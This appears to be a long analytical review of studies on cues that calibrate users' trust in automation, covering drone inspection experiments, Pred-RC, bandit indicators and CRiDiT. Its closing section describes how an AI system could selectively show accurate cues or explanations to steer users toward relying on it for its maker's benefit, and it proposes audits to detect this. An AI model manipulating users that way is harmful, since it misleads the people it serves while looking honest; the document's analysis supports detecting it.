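With only two buttons, the cue "This choice might not be a good idea" amounts to an instruction to press the other one, which a user can follow without knowing anything about the drone. Suppose someone ignores the weather and changes buttons only after a cue. They start on Auto and fly through eight checkpoints in fine weather, eight in a storm and eight more in fine weather. Under the rules as printed, they will choose manual control at 0%, 75% and 25% of the checkpoints in those three periods. This looks like recalibration, although the user has learned nothing about when the drone is reliable.

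Okamura and Yamada believe that the cue prompts users to notice what has changed and reconsider their trust. However, they suggest that the balloon's wording may have helped because it mentions the user's choice, and they recommend cues that point to a possible next action. This advice suits a cue that tells users what to do at least as well as one that prompts them to think.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* describes trust as calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. By that standard, a user who switches only because a balloon appeared has not calibrated their trust in the drone, even if they now press the right button. Their choice also no longer shows how their trust compares with their self-confidence, so the supervisor will record a success even if neither has changed.

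An employer may not mind obedience as long as the supervisor is right, but an obedient user will go back to old habits when the supervisor fails or when they move to a drone without one. To tell obedience from calibration, researchers could ask participants to estimate the drone's reliability in each kind of weather after the last cue, then have them fly through another storm with the cues turned off. They could also show a few false cues in fine weather, which a user who understands when the drone is reliable should be able to disregard.

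## Tests of cues in drone inspection under changing weather

Okamura and Yamada tested their cues in three online experiments with a simulated drone that became less reliable when a storm began. Every participant, cued or not, could see the reliability indicator throughout, so the experiments measure only the effect of adding a cue to the display. There is fairly good evidence that a worded cue makes people inspect by hand more often when a storm follows fine weather. The evidence for the other claimed effects is much weaker.

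### One long storm

For the first experiment, Okamura and Yamada recruited 194 people through a crowdsourcing service and randomly assigned them to five groups, one for each of the four cues and one without a cue. The researchers told participants that the drone's reliability was very high but could change with the weather. After three practice checkpoints and six in fine weather, the storm cut the drone's reliability from 90% to 50% for the rest of the flight.

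The analysis compares the six fine-weather checkpoints with checkpoints 10 to 15, leaving out the first three storm checkpoints. The last three columns of the table cover checkpoints 10 to 15.

| Cue | People | Manual rate, fine weather | Manual rate, storm | Sensitivity (d′), storm | Accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Warning sign | 18 | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
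| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Balloon with words | 29 | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Cartoon face | 19 | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |

Without a cue, people hardly reacted to the storm, although the best strategy was to inspect nearly every storm checkpoint by hand. Their rate of manual inspection rose by 7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The published test implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 20, so they may have responded a little.

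The manual rate rose by 46 points in the balloon group and also rose significantly in the other three cued groups. Okamura and Yamada conclude that cues in general changed behavior. But when they compared the groups directly during the storm, only the balloon group had a significantly higher manual rate than the uncued group. The balloon group also did better than the cartoon face group. Okamura and Yamada suggest that noise from the drone and the thunder may have drowned out the tone.

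The balloon group also needed fewer cues. The published rates for checkpoints 9 to 15 add up to about 2.3 cues per person in the balloon group, compared with 3.6 to 4.4 in the other groups. At checkpoint 15, 2 of the 29 people in the balloon group were cued, compared with 10 of the 18 in the warning sign group. The number of people cued in the balloon group fell from 14 at checkpoint 9 to 8 at checkpoint 11, rose to 11 by checkpoint 14, and then dropped to 2, though the paper describes the decline as gradual. Some people in this group probably tried Manual and went back to Auto.

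Part of the balloon's advantage over the warning sign may have existed before any cues appeared. At checkpoint 9, 48% of the balloon group got a cue, compared with 78% of the warning sign group. If cues could not appear before then, these rates reflect choices people made before seeing one.

The analysis also leaves out 78 of the 194 recruits (40%), who steered the drone far from the checkpoints and ran out of time before inspecting 15 of them. This could bias the comparison if the cues affected who finished, and the paper doesn't report how many people started in each group. If each group started with about 39, 75% of the balloon group and 72% of the uncued group finished, but only 46% of the warning sign group did. The comparison between the balloon and no cue is therefore probably the least biased, though it applies only to people who could fly the drone well enough to finish.

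### About half of the possible gain

Participants who inspected by hand during the storm were right 86% of the time. Together with the drone's 50%, this predicts how accurate each group should have been:

Balloon: 0.63 × 86% + 0.37 × 50% = 73%

No cue: 0.22 × 86% + 0.78 × 50% = 58%

The observed figures were 72% and 60%, so the change in reliance explains the gain without any improvement in how well people inspected. If everyone had inspected every checkpoint by hand, accuracy would have been 86%. By this calculation, the balloon closed 15 of the 28 percentage points between the uncued group and the best possible result, only about half of the gap.

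Even this estimate is somewhat high, because it ignores the storm's first three checkpoints. If the balloon group behaved like the uncued group at those checkpoints, its expected accuracy over all nine storm checkpoints falls to 68%. The 86% may also be too high for the average participant, since it comes only from people who chose to inspect by hand. In the separate test for the second experiment, where everyone had to inspect by hand, people got 79% right in the storm.

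Accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups, but this is weak evidence against the cue because each person contributed only six inspections. The 12-point gap between the balloon group and the uncued group is about twice its standard error, so it might have been significant if the experiment had compared only those two groups. The difference in sensitivity (d′), 0.92 versus 0.38, was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But both measures come from the same answers, so the sensitivity result doesn't independently confirm the gain in accuracy.

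### Fine weather and storms in turn

In Okamura and Yamada's second experiment, reliability both rose and fell. Seventy people, all of whom finished, inspected 24 checkpoints, and the weather changed after every eight. The only cue was the balloon, which now also appeared when people kept inspecting by hand in fine weather. The table shows how often they inspected by hand.

| Order of weather | Cue | People | First period | Second period | Third period |
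|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, storm, fine | No | 17 | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Fine, storm, fine | Yes | 18 | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Storm, fine, storm | No | 21 | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, fine, storm | Yes | 14 | 45% | 22% | 71% |

When the flight began in fine weather, the results resembled those of the first experiment. People who received no cues behaved almost the same in all three periods, while those who received cues inspected more by hand during the storm and went back to the drone afterward. During the storm, cues appeared at 48% of checkpoints 11 to 13 and at 19% of checkpoints 14 to 16.

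When the flight began in a storm, people without cues also adjusted. Their manual rate fell by a non-significant 14 points when the weather improved, then rose by a significant 31 points in the second storm. Okamura and Yamada suggest that 16 checkpoints were enough for these people to learn how the drone behaved. If so, people who use such a system daily may learn to switch without cues once they have been through a storm. The other order can't test this because nobody in those groups met a second storm.

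The paper tests each group only against itself, but its standard errors allow a rough comparison between groups. In the storm that followed fine weather, cued people had a manual rate 22 points higher than uncued people, with a standard error of about 11, so the difference is borderline. The first experiment found a stronger result in the same direction, which makes this one more believable.

The claim that the cue also corrects under-trust is based on the fine weather between two storms. During that period, the manual rate fell by 23 points with the cue and by 14 without it. Only the fall with the cue was significant, but the two falls differ by 9 points, which is less than the standard error of about 13. In the second storm, the manual rate was 8 points higher with the cue, again less than the standard error. In the storm at the start of the flight, the cue made no visible difference (45%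 against 46%), although it appeared at half of checkpoints 3 to 5.

These shifts have little effect on accuracy. The drone was right 88% of the time in fine weather and 50% in storms, while the people who inspected everything by hand in the separate test were right 83% and 79% of the time. Based on these figures, uncued people who started in fine weather would average 18.5 correct results out of 24, cued people 19.1, and people who always chose the better button 20.4. For flights that started in a storm, the averages would be 17.4, 17.6 and 19.7. Under-trust reduces accuracy only slightly in this task because the drone was only 5 percentage points better than the average person in fine weather. Someone who inspected all eight checkpoints of a fine spell by hand would lose 0.4 correct results, while someone who pressed Auto throughout a storm would lose 2.3.

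Okamura and Yamada also conclude from the sensitivity scores (d′) that cued people performed better and more consistently. In the storm that followed fine weather, they report a d′ of 1.29 with the cue and 1.02 without it, a difference of about twice the standard error. For what appears to be the same data, Okamura's thesis gives 1.25 and 1.12, a difference smaller than its standard error. People are far more accurate than the drone in a storm, so scores should rise with manual inspection. Yet uncued people scored 1.02 in a storm in which they inspected 28% of checkpoints by hand, and only 0.67 in one in which they inspected 63% by hand. With eight checkpoints per period, these scores are probably too erratic to show much.

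The results also can't show whether the cue calibrated trust or merely prompted people to switch. In both orders, the cued groups' manual rates follow the same pattern as those of the imaginary user who changes buttons only after a cue (63%, 25% and 75% when starting in a storm). However, that user would obey the first cue and need no more until the weather changed. In the group that started in fine weather, many people were still getting cues at the third to fifth checkpoints of the storm, so they evidently didn't obey at once. They may have been thinking it over or just needed several reminders.

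### Steering along a course

Okamura's thesis reports a third experiment with a continuous task. Participants had to keep a drone on a winding course 10 km long and about 10 meters wide. An autopilot could fly the whole way, but participants could take over at any time with the left and right arrow keys. Control returned to the autopilot 1.5 seconds after the last key press. A storm over the middle third of the course distorted the autopilot's measurement of its distance from the center line, so the autopilot often strayed. The cue was again a short text saying that choosing automatic or manual control might not be appropriate.

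Four of the 36 recruits strayed too far from the course to finish, which left 17 people in the group without cues and 15 in the group with them. Another 20 people had earlier flown the course entirely by hand.

| | Fine weather | Storm | Fine weather again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the autopilot | 93% | 69% | 91% |
| Success rate of people steering only by hand | 79% | 80% | 81% |
| Manual rate without cues | 67% | 69% | 57% |
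| Manual rate with cues | 51% | 74% | 48% |
| Cue rate | 38% | 10% | 30% |

In the pothole tasks most people relied on the drone too much, but here they relied on it too little. People who received no cues steered by hand for two thirds of the first fine stretch, although the indicator showed the autopilot was highly reliable. In a questionnaire, 40% of participants said they took over when they thought the drone was about to leave the course. Okamura concludes that the drone's visible movements influenced trust more than the indicator did. The method may exaggerate under-trust, because one tap to correct the course counts as 1.5 seconds of manual control.

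The manual rate changed significantly between fine weather and the storm only in the group that got cues, but Okamura again didn't compare the two groups directly. In the storm, they differed by only 5 points. The largest difference was in the first fine stretch, where the cued group's rate was 16 points lower, with a standard error of about 8.5. If the cue worked here, it probably did so mainly by discouraging people from interfering with a good autopilot.

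Cued people also stayed closer to the center line, averaging 2.39 meters from it compared with 3.51 for uncued people. The autopilot alone averaged 2.72 meters, and people who steered only by hand averaged 3.06. Uncued people therefore did worse on average than the autopilot did alone. The overall test found no significant difference among the groups, and the comparison between cued and uncued people narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The thesis reports the size of this effect as 2.77 standard deviations, but its own test statistic and group sizes imply about 0.9.

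Okamura suggests that the cue had a weaker effect here because people had to read it while steering, and that a sign or a sound might work better. This would reverse the ranking from the first experiment, in which words did best, so the best cue for one task may not be the best for another.

### Why the indicator was not enough

Continuous displays helped pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment and drivers in Seppelt and Lee's simulator. Okamura and Yamada consider their result at odds with such findings, but the contradiction is smaller than it looks because the experiments compared different things. McGuirl and Sarter compared pilots who had an updated display with pilots who didn't. In the drone experiments everyone had the indicator, so the results can't show how people would have behaved without it. The indicator was not enough to make most people switch in their first storm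 after fine weather, but it may still have had some effect.

Okamura and Yamada explain the result with a model by Mirnig and colleagues in which trust calibration has four stages: perception, understanding, prediction and adaptation. Uncued participants may have perceived that the indicator had dropped without working out what this meant for the inspections. A longer flight might have helped them. The second experiment gives this idea some support, since uncued participants who had already been through one storm inspected much more by hand in the next.

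In the second paper, Okamura and Yamada give another explanation: people got no new evidence until they changed their behavior. This fits people who kept inspecting by hand in fine weather. It fits less well for people who pressed Auto in a storm, because they saw a verdict and a photograph each time, and in three inspections at 50% reliability there is an 88% chance of at least one error. But to notice an error, they had to find the pothole, or see that there was none, in a dark picture within three seconds.

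Participants may also have lost confidence in themselves. The storm darkened the photographs, so they could reasonably have expected to do worse by eye. Anyone who expected to get less than half right would have pressed Auto even if they believed the indicator. The balloon could correct this mistake because it signaled that their choice was probably wrong, whatever the reason. This explanation fits the results of the pothole experiments at least as well as the two Okamura and Yamada propose.

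Haste is a less convincing explanation. Even in the second experiment, where people had plenty of time, those who started in fine weather and received no cue raised their manual rate by only 5 points in the storm. Haste may still have played some part, since participants knew their completion time would count toward their score.

The instructions may have contributed too. Okamura reports that people who started in fine weather read that the automatic inspection was "almost perfect, close to 100%". Those who started in a storm read only that it was accurate. Without cues, the first group inspected 28% of checkpoints by hand in their first storm and the second group 46%, although the drone's reliability was the same. The difference could be due to chance, because its standard error is about 12 points. If it is real, the experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from that of eight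 good results in a row.

These explanations call for different remedies. *The Belief Update Gate* argues that when people's stated beliefs change but their reliance does not, the system may need to make clearer what the belief implies for the decision, for example by showing the user's own accuracy beside the drone's. If participants never lowered their estimate of the drone's accuracy, a designer should instead make the indicator more noticeable or believable. Asking participants during the storm how often they thought the drone was right would have helped distinguish these cases.

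### Trust that nobody measured

None of the three analyses includes a measure of trust, so they infer it from which control people used. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) offers some support for that inference from other tasks, in which users reported their trust in an AI assistant. Higher reported trust went with more over-reliance (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78) and less under-reliance (−0.74 to −0.90). These correlations are between averages for each level of trust, which usually makes a relationship look stronger than it is for individual decisions. They also don't show whether the balloon changed anyone's trust. Wischnewski and colleagues, whose survey includes the pothole task, conclude that weak measurement often limits what studies of trust calibration can show about the methods they test.

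The potholes were simulated as well. They were dark brown shapes drawn on road images, and the experimenters set the drone's error rate instead of using a real detector. This gave them the precise control over reliability that a study of reliance needs. But reliability fell by about 40 percentage points, far more than the 8 to 11 points that He and colleagues found for vision models. After a smaller fall, the user and the system may be almost equally accurate, and a cue would then help little. Participants also got no outcome feedback. If an employer audited inspections and shared the results, people could learn from them and might need fewer cues.

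There seems to be no independent replication as of late 2026. Okamura and Yamada (2020) also published a journal article on a visual search task and a navigation task in the simulated drone environment, and again concluded that cues worked better than a continuous display. The article comes from the same team and may report some of the same data, so it adds little independent support.

A replication would need larger groups. The online studies that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed averaged 232 participants, twice as many as the largest drone experiment analyzed. Based on the spread of manual rates in the second experiment, about 35 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 22-point effect like the one in the storm after fine weather. Detecting a 10-point effect like the one in the fine spell between storms would take about 180 per group, roughly ten times as many as took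 part.

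## Choosing when a cue is worth giving

A cue takes time to read and interrupts whatever the user is doing, so it can cost more than it gains. Let r₁ be the chance that the user chooses the system if a cue appears, and r₀ the chance if it doesn't. R is again the system's reliability, H the user's capability and V the value of a correct decision. Then:

value of a cue = (r₁ − r₀) × (R − H) × V − cost of the interruption

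Suppose a correct inspection is worth $10 and reading a cue costs the equivalent of 40 cents. In a storm, the drone is right 50% of the time and the user 75%. A cue that lowers the chance of pressing Auto from 80% to 50% gains 0.3 × 0.25 × $10 = 75 cents, so it is worth giving. In the fine weather of the second drone experiment, the drone was right 88% of the time and the average person 83%. A cue that raises the chance of pressing Auto from 20% to 50% gains only 15 cents, so it is not worth giving. Okamura and Yamada's three-choice rule could trigger either cue, because it depends only on whether the user or the system is better, not on the size of the difference.

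Unnecessary cues also make later ones less effective. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of anesthesia in which health care workers took many alarms to be false and ignored them, as baggage screeners did. For a user who has stopped reading cues, r₁ equals r₀, so a cue has no benefit but still interrupts. None of the methods below accounts for this future loss when deciding whether to show a cue.

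### Predicting what a cue would do

The three-choice rule waits for the user to choose wrongly twice. Fukuchi and Yamada's alternative, Pred-RC (Predictive Reliance Calibrator), decides before the user chooses. For each task, it predicts r₁ and r₀ and compares both with p, the probability that the system will get that task right:

gap without a cue = |r₀ − p|

gap with a cue = |r₁ − p|

show the cue if (gap without − gap with) > threshold

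At a threshold of zero, Pred-RC shows every cue that it predicts will help. A higher threshold leaves out those that would help only a little. (The paper prints the last inequality the other way round, which contradicts its own account of the threshold.)

In one case from the experiment, the system had an 85.4% chance of success. Pred-RC predicted a 34.9% chance that the participant would choose the system without a cue and a 65.7% chance with one. The cue would therefore narrow the gap between predicted reliance and the system's chance of success by 30.8 percentage points, from 50.5 to 19.7. Pred-RC showed the cue, and the participant correctly chose the system.

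Participants were given 60 CAPTCHAs, the distorted images of characters that websites use to keep out bots. For each one, they either typed the characters themselves or left it to an AI. The cue was the AI's confidence in its answer. The AI had trained on only two of the four kinds of image, and Fukuchi and Yamada chose a mix of images on which it was right half the time.

The researchers first collected choices from 151 people, showing cues at random on anywhere from 0% to 100% of images. They used these data to train a neural network to predict a person's next choice from the images, cues and choices so far, and from whether the person's own answers had matched the AI's. It predicted up to 81.6% of choices correctly. Another 52 people then did the task with Pred-RC choosing when to show cues.

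Fukuchi and Yamada scored participants with the F-score, which combines the share of images given to the AI that it could read with the share of AI-readable images that participants gave to it. When cues came at random, participants scored lower with fewer cues. With Pred-RC, the number of cues made little difference over the range tested. A participant with a target of 20% would see about 12 cues in 60 images, compared with 60 under a constant display.

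This is good evidence that Pred-RC beats random timing, though the comparison group was the earlier 151 people, not a group assigned at the same time. It doesn't show that predicting each person's choices is necessary. Of the 45 participants who left comments, 21 said they had relied on visual features such as a blue background. A much simpler rule, showing the AI's confidence the first few times each kind of image appears, might have worked as well.

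Pred-RC also made mistakes. One participant saw the AI fail on three images in a row and began typing the answers. Two images later, Pred-RC still estimated a roughly 96% chance that the participant would choose the AI, with or without a cue, so it showed none. The participant typed the answer, although the AI would have been right. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that the network had learned to predict reliance on the AI for images with a blue background and gave too little weight to the recent failures.

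A deeper problem is that Pred-RC is designed to make the probability of reliance equal the system's probability of success, which amounts to the probability matching seen in the glass factory. Suppose the system has a 60% chance of being right, the user alone has a 40% chance, and a cue would lower the chance that the user relies on the system from 95% to 60%. Pred-RC would show the cue because it closes the gap between reliance and success, but the cue would lower expected accuracy from 59% to 52%.

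Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that Pred-RC ignores user capability. Participants who typed the answer were right 84.4% of the time, while the AI's predicted accuracy in the worked case was 85.4%. If the participants' average held for that image, the cue raised expected accuracy by 0.308 × 1 percentage point, or about 0.3 points. A designer could account for capability by putting Pred-RC's predictions of r₁ and r₀ into the formula at the start of this section.

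### Learning from outcomes when to follow the system

Predicting a user's choice doesn't reveal which choice is better. In *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, Henrique and Santos (2025) try to learn which is better from results. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options, receives a reward, and learns which option earns the most reward in which circumstances. Here the circumstances include the facts of the case, the AI's answer and the person's answers. The bandit estimates the best answer, and the indicator marks each opinion as one to trust if it matches that estimate.

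One version, LinUCB, predicts the reward for each answer as a weighted sum of these inputs. It adds a bonus for answers whose reward is still uncertain, so it keeps trying them. The other two versions use a decision tree and a small neural network.

Henrique and Santos measure calibration by the reward lost:

trust calibration distance = total reward for the best possible decisions − total reward received

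A distance of zero means the team made the best decision every time. But the measure counts bad luck as poor calibration, as the reliance ratios described earlier do. If a user rightly presses Auto at 100 fine-weather checkpoints and the drone is wrong at 10 of them, the distance is still about 10. The distance also grows with the number of decisions, so one must divide by that number to compare sessions of different lengths.

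The researchers tested the indicator on records of past experiments. The table gives the total scores for one group from each data set, with the best version of the bandit.

| Task | Decisions | Best possible | People with AI advice | AI alone | Best bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether someone wants a second date | 2,400 | 2,400 | 1,537 | 1,680 | 2,263 (LinUCB) |
| Estimating whether a released defendant will violate the terms | 11,000 | 1,100,000 | 635,340 | 663,560 | 744,700 (decision tree) |
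| Diagnosing bowel lesions from video | 8,619 | 8,619 | 5,979 | 6,303 | 7,858 (neural network) |

In the dating task, the calibration distance fell from 863 to about 137. Henrique and Santos report that rewards rose by 10% to 38% overall, which roughly fits a comparison with the AI alone. Their main results show gains of 14% to 51% over people who had AI advice.

These gains probably overstate how well the indicator could work on new cases. In the first dating experiment, the AI scored exactly 70% in all three groups, although the groups made different numbers of decisions. That would happen if every participant judged the same small set of people. The bandit would then encounter each case many times and could learn its answer. In a later dating experiment, it was right up to 99.6% of the time, which is hard to believe for forecasts of strangers' feelings unless the algorithm had already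 learned the answers.

The result for defendants has a different weakness. The decision tree earned the same total in all 100 runs, each with the data in a new order. It averaged 67.7 points per case, which is what it would get by forecasting a risk of 0% for everyone if about 32% of defendants violated the terms. The scoring rule subtracts the distance between the forecast and the outcome (0 or 100) from 100, so it favors extreme forecasts. Forecasting a risk of 30% for everyone would be much closer to the truth but would earn only about 57 points. A designer who copied this result might end up with an indicator that signals users to ignore every warning.

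No live user saw the indicator, so nobody knows whether people would follow it. It also needs accurate data on the outcome immediately after each decision, which a pothole drone rarely has. Because a different version performed best on each data set, a designer would have to test several on past data before choosing one.

### Simulating the user's memory

Lebiere and colleagues simulate how a user comes to trust a system in the first place. Their model uses ACT-R, a general computer model of human memory and learning. It stores each past decision as a set of three things: the situation, the choice and the outcome. To form an expectation, it blends the outcomes of similar past situations, giving more weight to memories that are easier to recall. How easy a memory is to recall depends on its activation:

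activation = ln(sum of t^−0.5) + random noise

Here t is the time since each occasion on which the user formed or recalled the memory, so frequent and recent experiences count most. In a simplified version with no noise and equally similar situations, a result from one checkpoint ago might have a weight of 1, one from four checkpoints ago 0.5, and one from 16 checkpoints ago 0.25. If the latest result was an error and the two older ones were correct, the user's estimate of reliability is 0.75 ÷ 1.75 = 43%, compared with 67% if all three counted equally.

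The model simulated people searching aerial images for a target. On each trial, they could get a hint from an automated assistant, which was right 70% of the time, or wait five seconds for one from a human commander, who was always right. Information about the age of the data and the number of sensors helped them judge whether to use the assistant. The model's average estimates of the assistant's reliability ranged from 77% to 81%, depending on the information shown, and people's ratings ranged from 74% to 82%.

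This match is less impressive than it seems, because the researchers developed the model using data from the same 16 people. The people's and the model's estimates are also both above the true 70%. One reason may be that both mostly chose the assistant when it was likely to be right, so their estimates were based on cases where it did better than usual.

Lebiere and colleagues also used the model to predict the effect of occasional unexpected failures by the assistant. The simulated user turned away from the assistant more when failures were concentrated in the first third of the trials than when the same number were spread throughout. The share of trials on which the user chose the commander was 7 to 9 percentage points higher. The table of results shows slightly higher estimates of the assistant's reliability than without any failures, but the text reports lower ones. Until this discrepancy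 is resolved, designers should be careful about treating the model's estimate as a measure of the user's trust.

A designer could time cues by feeding a user's actual history into such a model and simulating the next choice with and without a cue. This would need much less data from earlier users than Pred-RC does, because the model's settings are standard values for human memory. Lebiere and colleagues propose using the model to support calibration but tested it only in simulations.

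### Systems that ask for help

A cue can also be a request for help. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, built an image classifier that displays such a request when it is likely to be wrong. Participants had five seconds to decide whether to label the image themselves. They then saw the classifier's label and confidence and rated their trust in it.

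Each participant worked with two classifiers that were each right 80% of the time. One used the probability it assigned to its chosen label as its confidence. The other had an extra neural network trained to predict whether the label was correct. Eight people took part in each of two rounds, and each person judged 50 images with each classifier.

In the first round, participants using the classifier with learned self-assessment made fewer needless takeovers (4.1 against 9.4 per session) and let fewer errors through (2.4 against 4.8). The team labeled 95% of images correctly, compared with 90%. Almost all of that difference came from the errors let through, since people could easily label clear pictures of cats and airplanes. Trust was about 34% higher in the first round and 52% higher in the second.

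The experiment shows the benefit of better confidence estimates but leaves open whether modeling trust contributed anything. In the second round, the system predicted each person's trust and used the prediction to decide when to ask for help, but it did so with both classifiers. The trust predictions also relied on knowing whether the classifier had been right, which a system in use may not learn in time.

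The first round used a simpler rule, in which the classifier prompted participants for help when its confidence was below 50%. This threshold dropped by five points each time a participant ignored a prompt and rose by five each time a participant took over without one. Ten ignored prompts in a row would lower the threshold to zero, and the classifier would never issue another. The rule would therefore end prompts for the users who most need them, those who let the classifier's errors through.

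Warmsley and colleagues say that they aim to calibrate trust and that higher trust is a by-product. But a trust rating doesn't show whether a 34% increase in trust is the right amount. The evidence from takeovers and errors is better, though it comes from 16 engineers and scientists at the company that developed the system and has applied for a patent on it.

### Comparing two estimated scores

The *CRiDiT* testbed warns users when their estimated trust differs too much from the system's estimated trustworthiness, so its warnings depend heavily on how both are estimated. Fifteen people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, producing 144 logged steps. The trust score came mainly from whether they accepted each answer, and partly from their ratings. The trustworthiness score came from an observer, who entered positive or negative evidence and judged how serious it was. The observer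 also secretly introduced flaws into some answers. The scores therefore can't show whether the software could detect unreliability by itself.

The system departed from its design in three ways. The designers set the initial trustworthiness score at 0.925, the chatbot model's result on a general knowledge test. Such a test is a poor measure of how well a chatbot analyzes a particular employment dispute. Participants' initial trust scores were between 0.54 and 0.75, so the system classed all 15 as under-trusting before they had asked the chatbot anything.

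The thresholds also failed to adjust for risk as intended. The designers set the smallest threshold, 0.06, for legal tasks so that the system would act soonest where mistakes mattered most, and set larger ones for financial (0.07) and hiring tasks (0.08). Yet the gap exceeded the threshold on only 64% of legal steps, compared with 82% of financial and 69% of hiring steps, because gaps were smaller in the legal sessions. Overall, the gap exceeded the threshold on 103 of the 144 steps. Bringing that down to half would have required a threshold of about 0.15.

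The third departure was in the remedy for over-trust. The design called for explanations, but correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap in all six such cases, while adding further explanation did so in only one of four. This is partly because a correction counted as positive evidence and so raised the trustworthiness score, which narrows the gap even if the user's trust doesn't change.

A supervisor also raises false alarms when it judges users' trust before they have seen the evidence. In one session, a flaw lowered the trustworthiness score to 0.49 before the participant had seen the flawed answer, and the system recorded severe over-trust. The participant's trust score fell at the next step, once they had read the answer.

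The fixed warning for over-trust, which told users to check the output, had little visible effect. When it appeared alone, the trust score stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps. Cue fatigue is a plausible explanation because so many steps needed intervention, but participants may have ignored the warning from the start. The trust score also stayed the same after 16 of 25 drops in the trustworthiness score, so it may have been slow to change in general.

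### Which method to use

The table compares the methods, including Okamura and Yamada's rule.

| Method | What it must know | How it can fail | How it has been tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-choice rule | Whether the user or the system is better now | Acts late; cues the wrong users if the ranking is wrong | Three online experiments with a control group |
| Pred-RC | The system's chance of success on each task; many earlier users' choices | Mispredicts a user; ignores user capability | 52 people, against an earlier group with random cues |
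| Bandit indicator | Correct outcomes, immediately | Learns repeated cases or exploits the scoring rule | Old data only |
| Memory model | What the user has seen, chosen and experienced | May not fit an individual user | Simulations, based on data from 16 people |
| Self-assessing classifier | When it is likely to be wrong; how the user responds to requests | May stop asking users who ignore it | 16 company staff, with two kinds of confidence |
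| CRiDiT | Trust and trustworthiness on comparable scales | Mistakes differences of scale or timing for misplaced trust | 15 people, no control group |

A designer who knows only the average accuracy of users and system in each condition can use the three-choice rule. Pred-RC becomes practical once an operator has records of many users who were shown cues at random. The randomness matters because if past cues appeared only when users were already going wrong, a model may learn to associate cues with bad choices.

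The bandit is better suited to estimating whose answer is likely to be right than to deciding when to interrupt. It could supply that estimate to either of the other two methods if outcomes arrive quickly. There is less reason to build a trust score like CRiDiT's. A cue's value depends on what the user will do and which option is better. A designer can check predictions of both against what happens, but can't check in that way whether 0.65 on a trust scale matches 0.65 on a trustworthiness scale.

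### Steering users

A system that can predict how users will react to a cue can also choose cues that serve its maker. In *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) built X-Selector, which comes close to doing this, though with benign aims. It predicts what a user will do after seeing each possible combination of explanations, then shows the combination expected to bring the user's decision closest to the one the AI rates best.

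They tested it in a simulated stock market. Each day for 60 days, participants saw an AI's forecast and some of nine available explanations. The nine consisted of a highlighted chart and two sentences for each possible forecast (rising, steady or falling). A language model had written the sentences to justify all three forecasts. Participants did not see the trade the AI preferred.

When the forecasts were 75% accurate, participants' trades followed the AI's preferences more closely than those of earlier groups who had seen all the explanations or only those for the most likely forecast, and they generally earned more. When accuracy was 33%, no better than chance, X-Selector did not bring participants' trades closer to the AI's preferences or improve their results. Fukuchi and Yamada suggest that participants noticed the AI's poor record and decided for themselves.

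That is only partly reassuring. With 35 people in the low-accuracy group, the study could have missed a modest influence. A maker who wants users to rely more on a system also doesn't need to offer bad advice. If people resist only visibly poor systems, a system that is usually right can steer them when it is wrong.

Suppose the drone's maker earns $1 for every automatic inspection, and each correct inspection is worth $10 to the road authority. The maker's $1 then equals the value of 10 percentage points of accuracy. Software that maximized the combined value to both would urge a user who gets 75% of inspections right to press Auto whenever the drone's reliability was above 65%. The authority would lose up to 10 correct inspections in 100, and the cues would look the same as honest ones.

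Steering doesn't require false statements either. In the earlier invented example, the drone's confidence in fine weather averaged 98% at half the checkpoints and less at the others. Software that displayed confidence only when it was near 98% would show accurate figures but lead users to overestimate the drone. A manufacturer could also make the alternative look worse. When Lebiere and colleagues made the human commander less reliable early on, the share of trials in which the simulated user chose the commander fell from 28% to 10% in one condition, although the automated assistant had not improved.

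*Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* warns that human-like conversation can also push trust beyond what a system deserves, and that marketing can make a system's purpose seem more trustworthy than it is. A poor starting estimate can unintentionally have a similar effect. In *CRiDiT*, the initial score of 0.925 placed every participant in the under-trust category, which called for a message that the system performs well in general and that users can rely on it.

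Software could steer users toward greater use by giving every justified cue to use the system more but only half of the justified cues to use it less. Checking the displayed cues would not reveal this, because each one would be correct. An auditor also needs a log of the decisions where no cue appeared, along with the estimates of reliability, capability and the user's likely choice at the time. The auditor could then run the software on two groups of simulated users, one that over-trusts the system and one that under-trusts it by the same amount, with the same accuracy at stake, and compare how often each group gets a cue. The reliability estimates need a separate check against audited results, preferably by someone who doesn't profit from greater use, because inflated estimates would make biased cues look justified.
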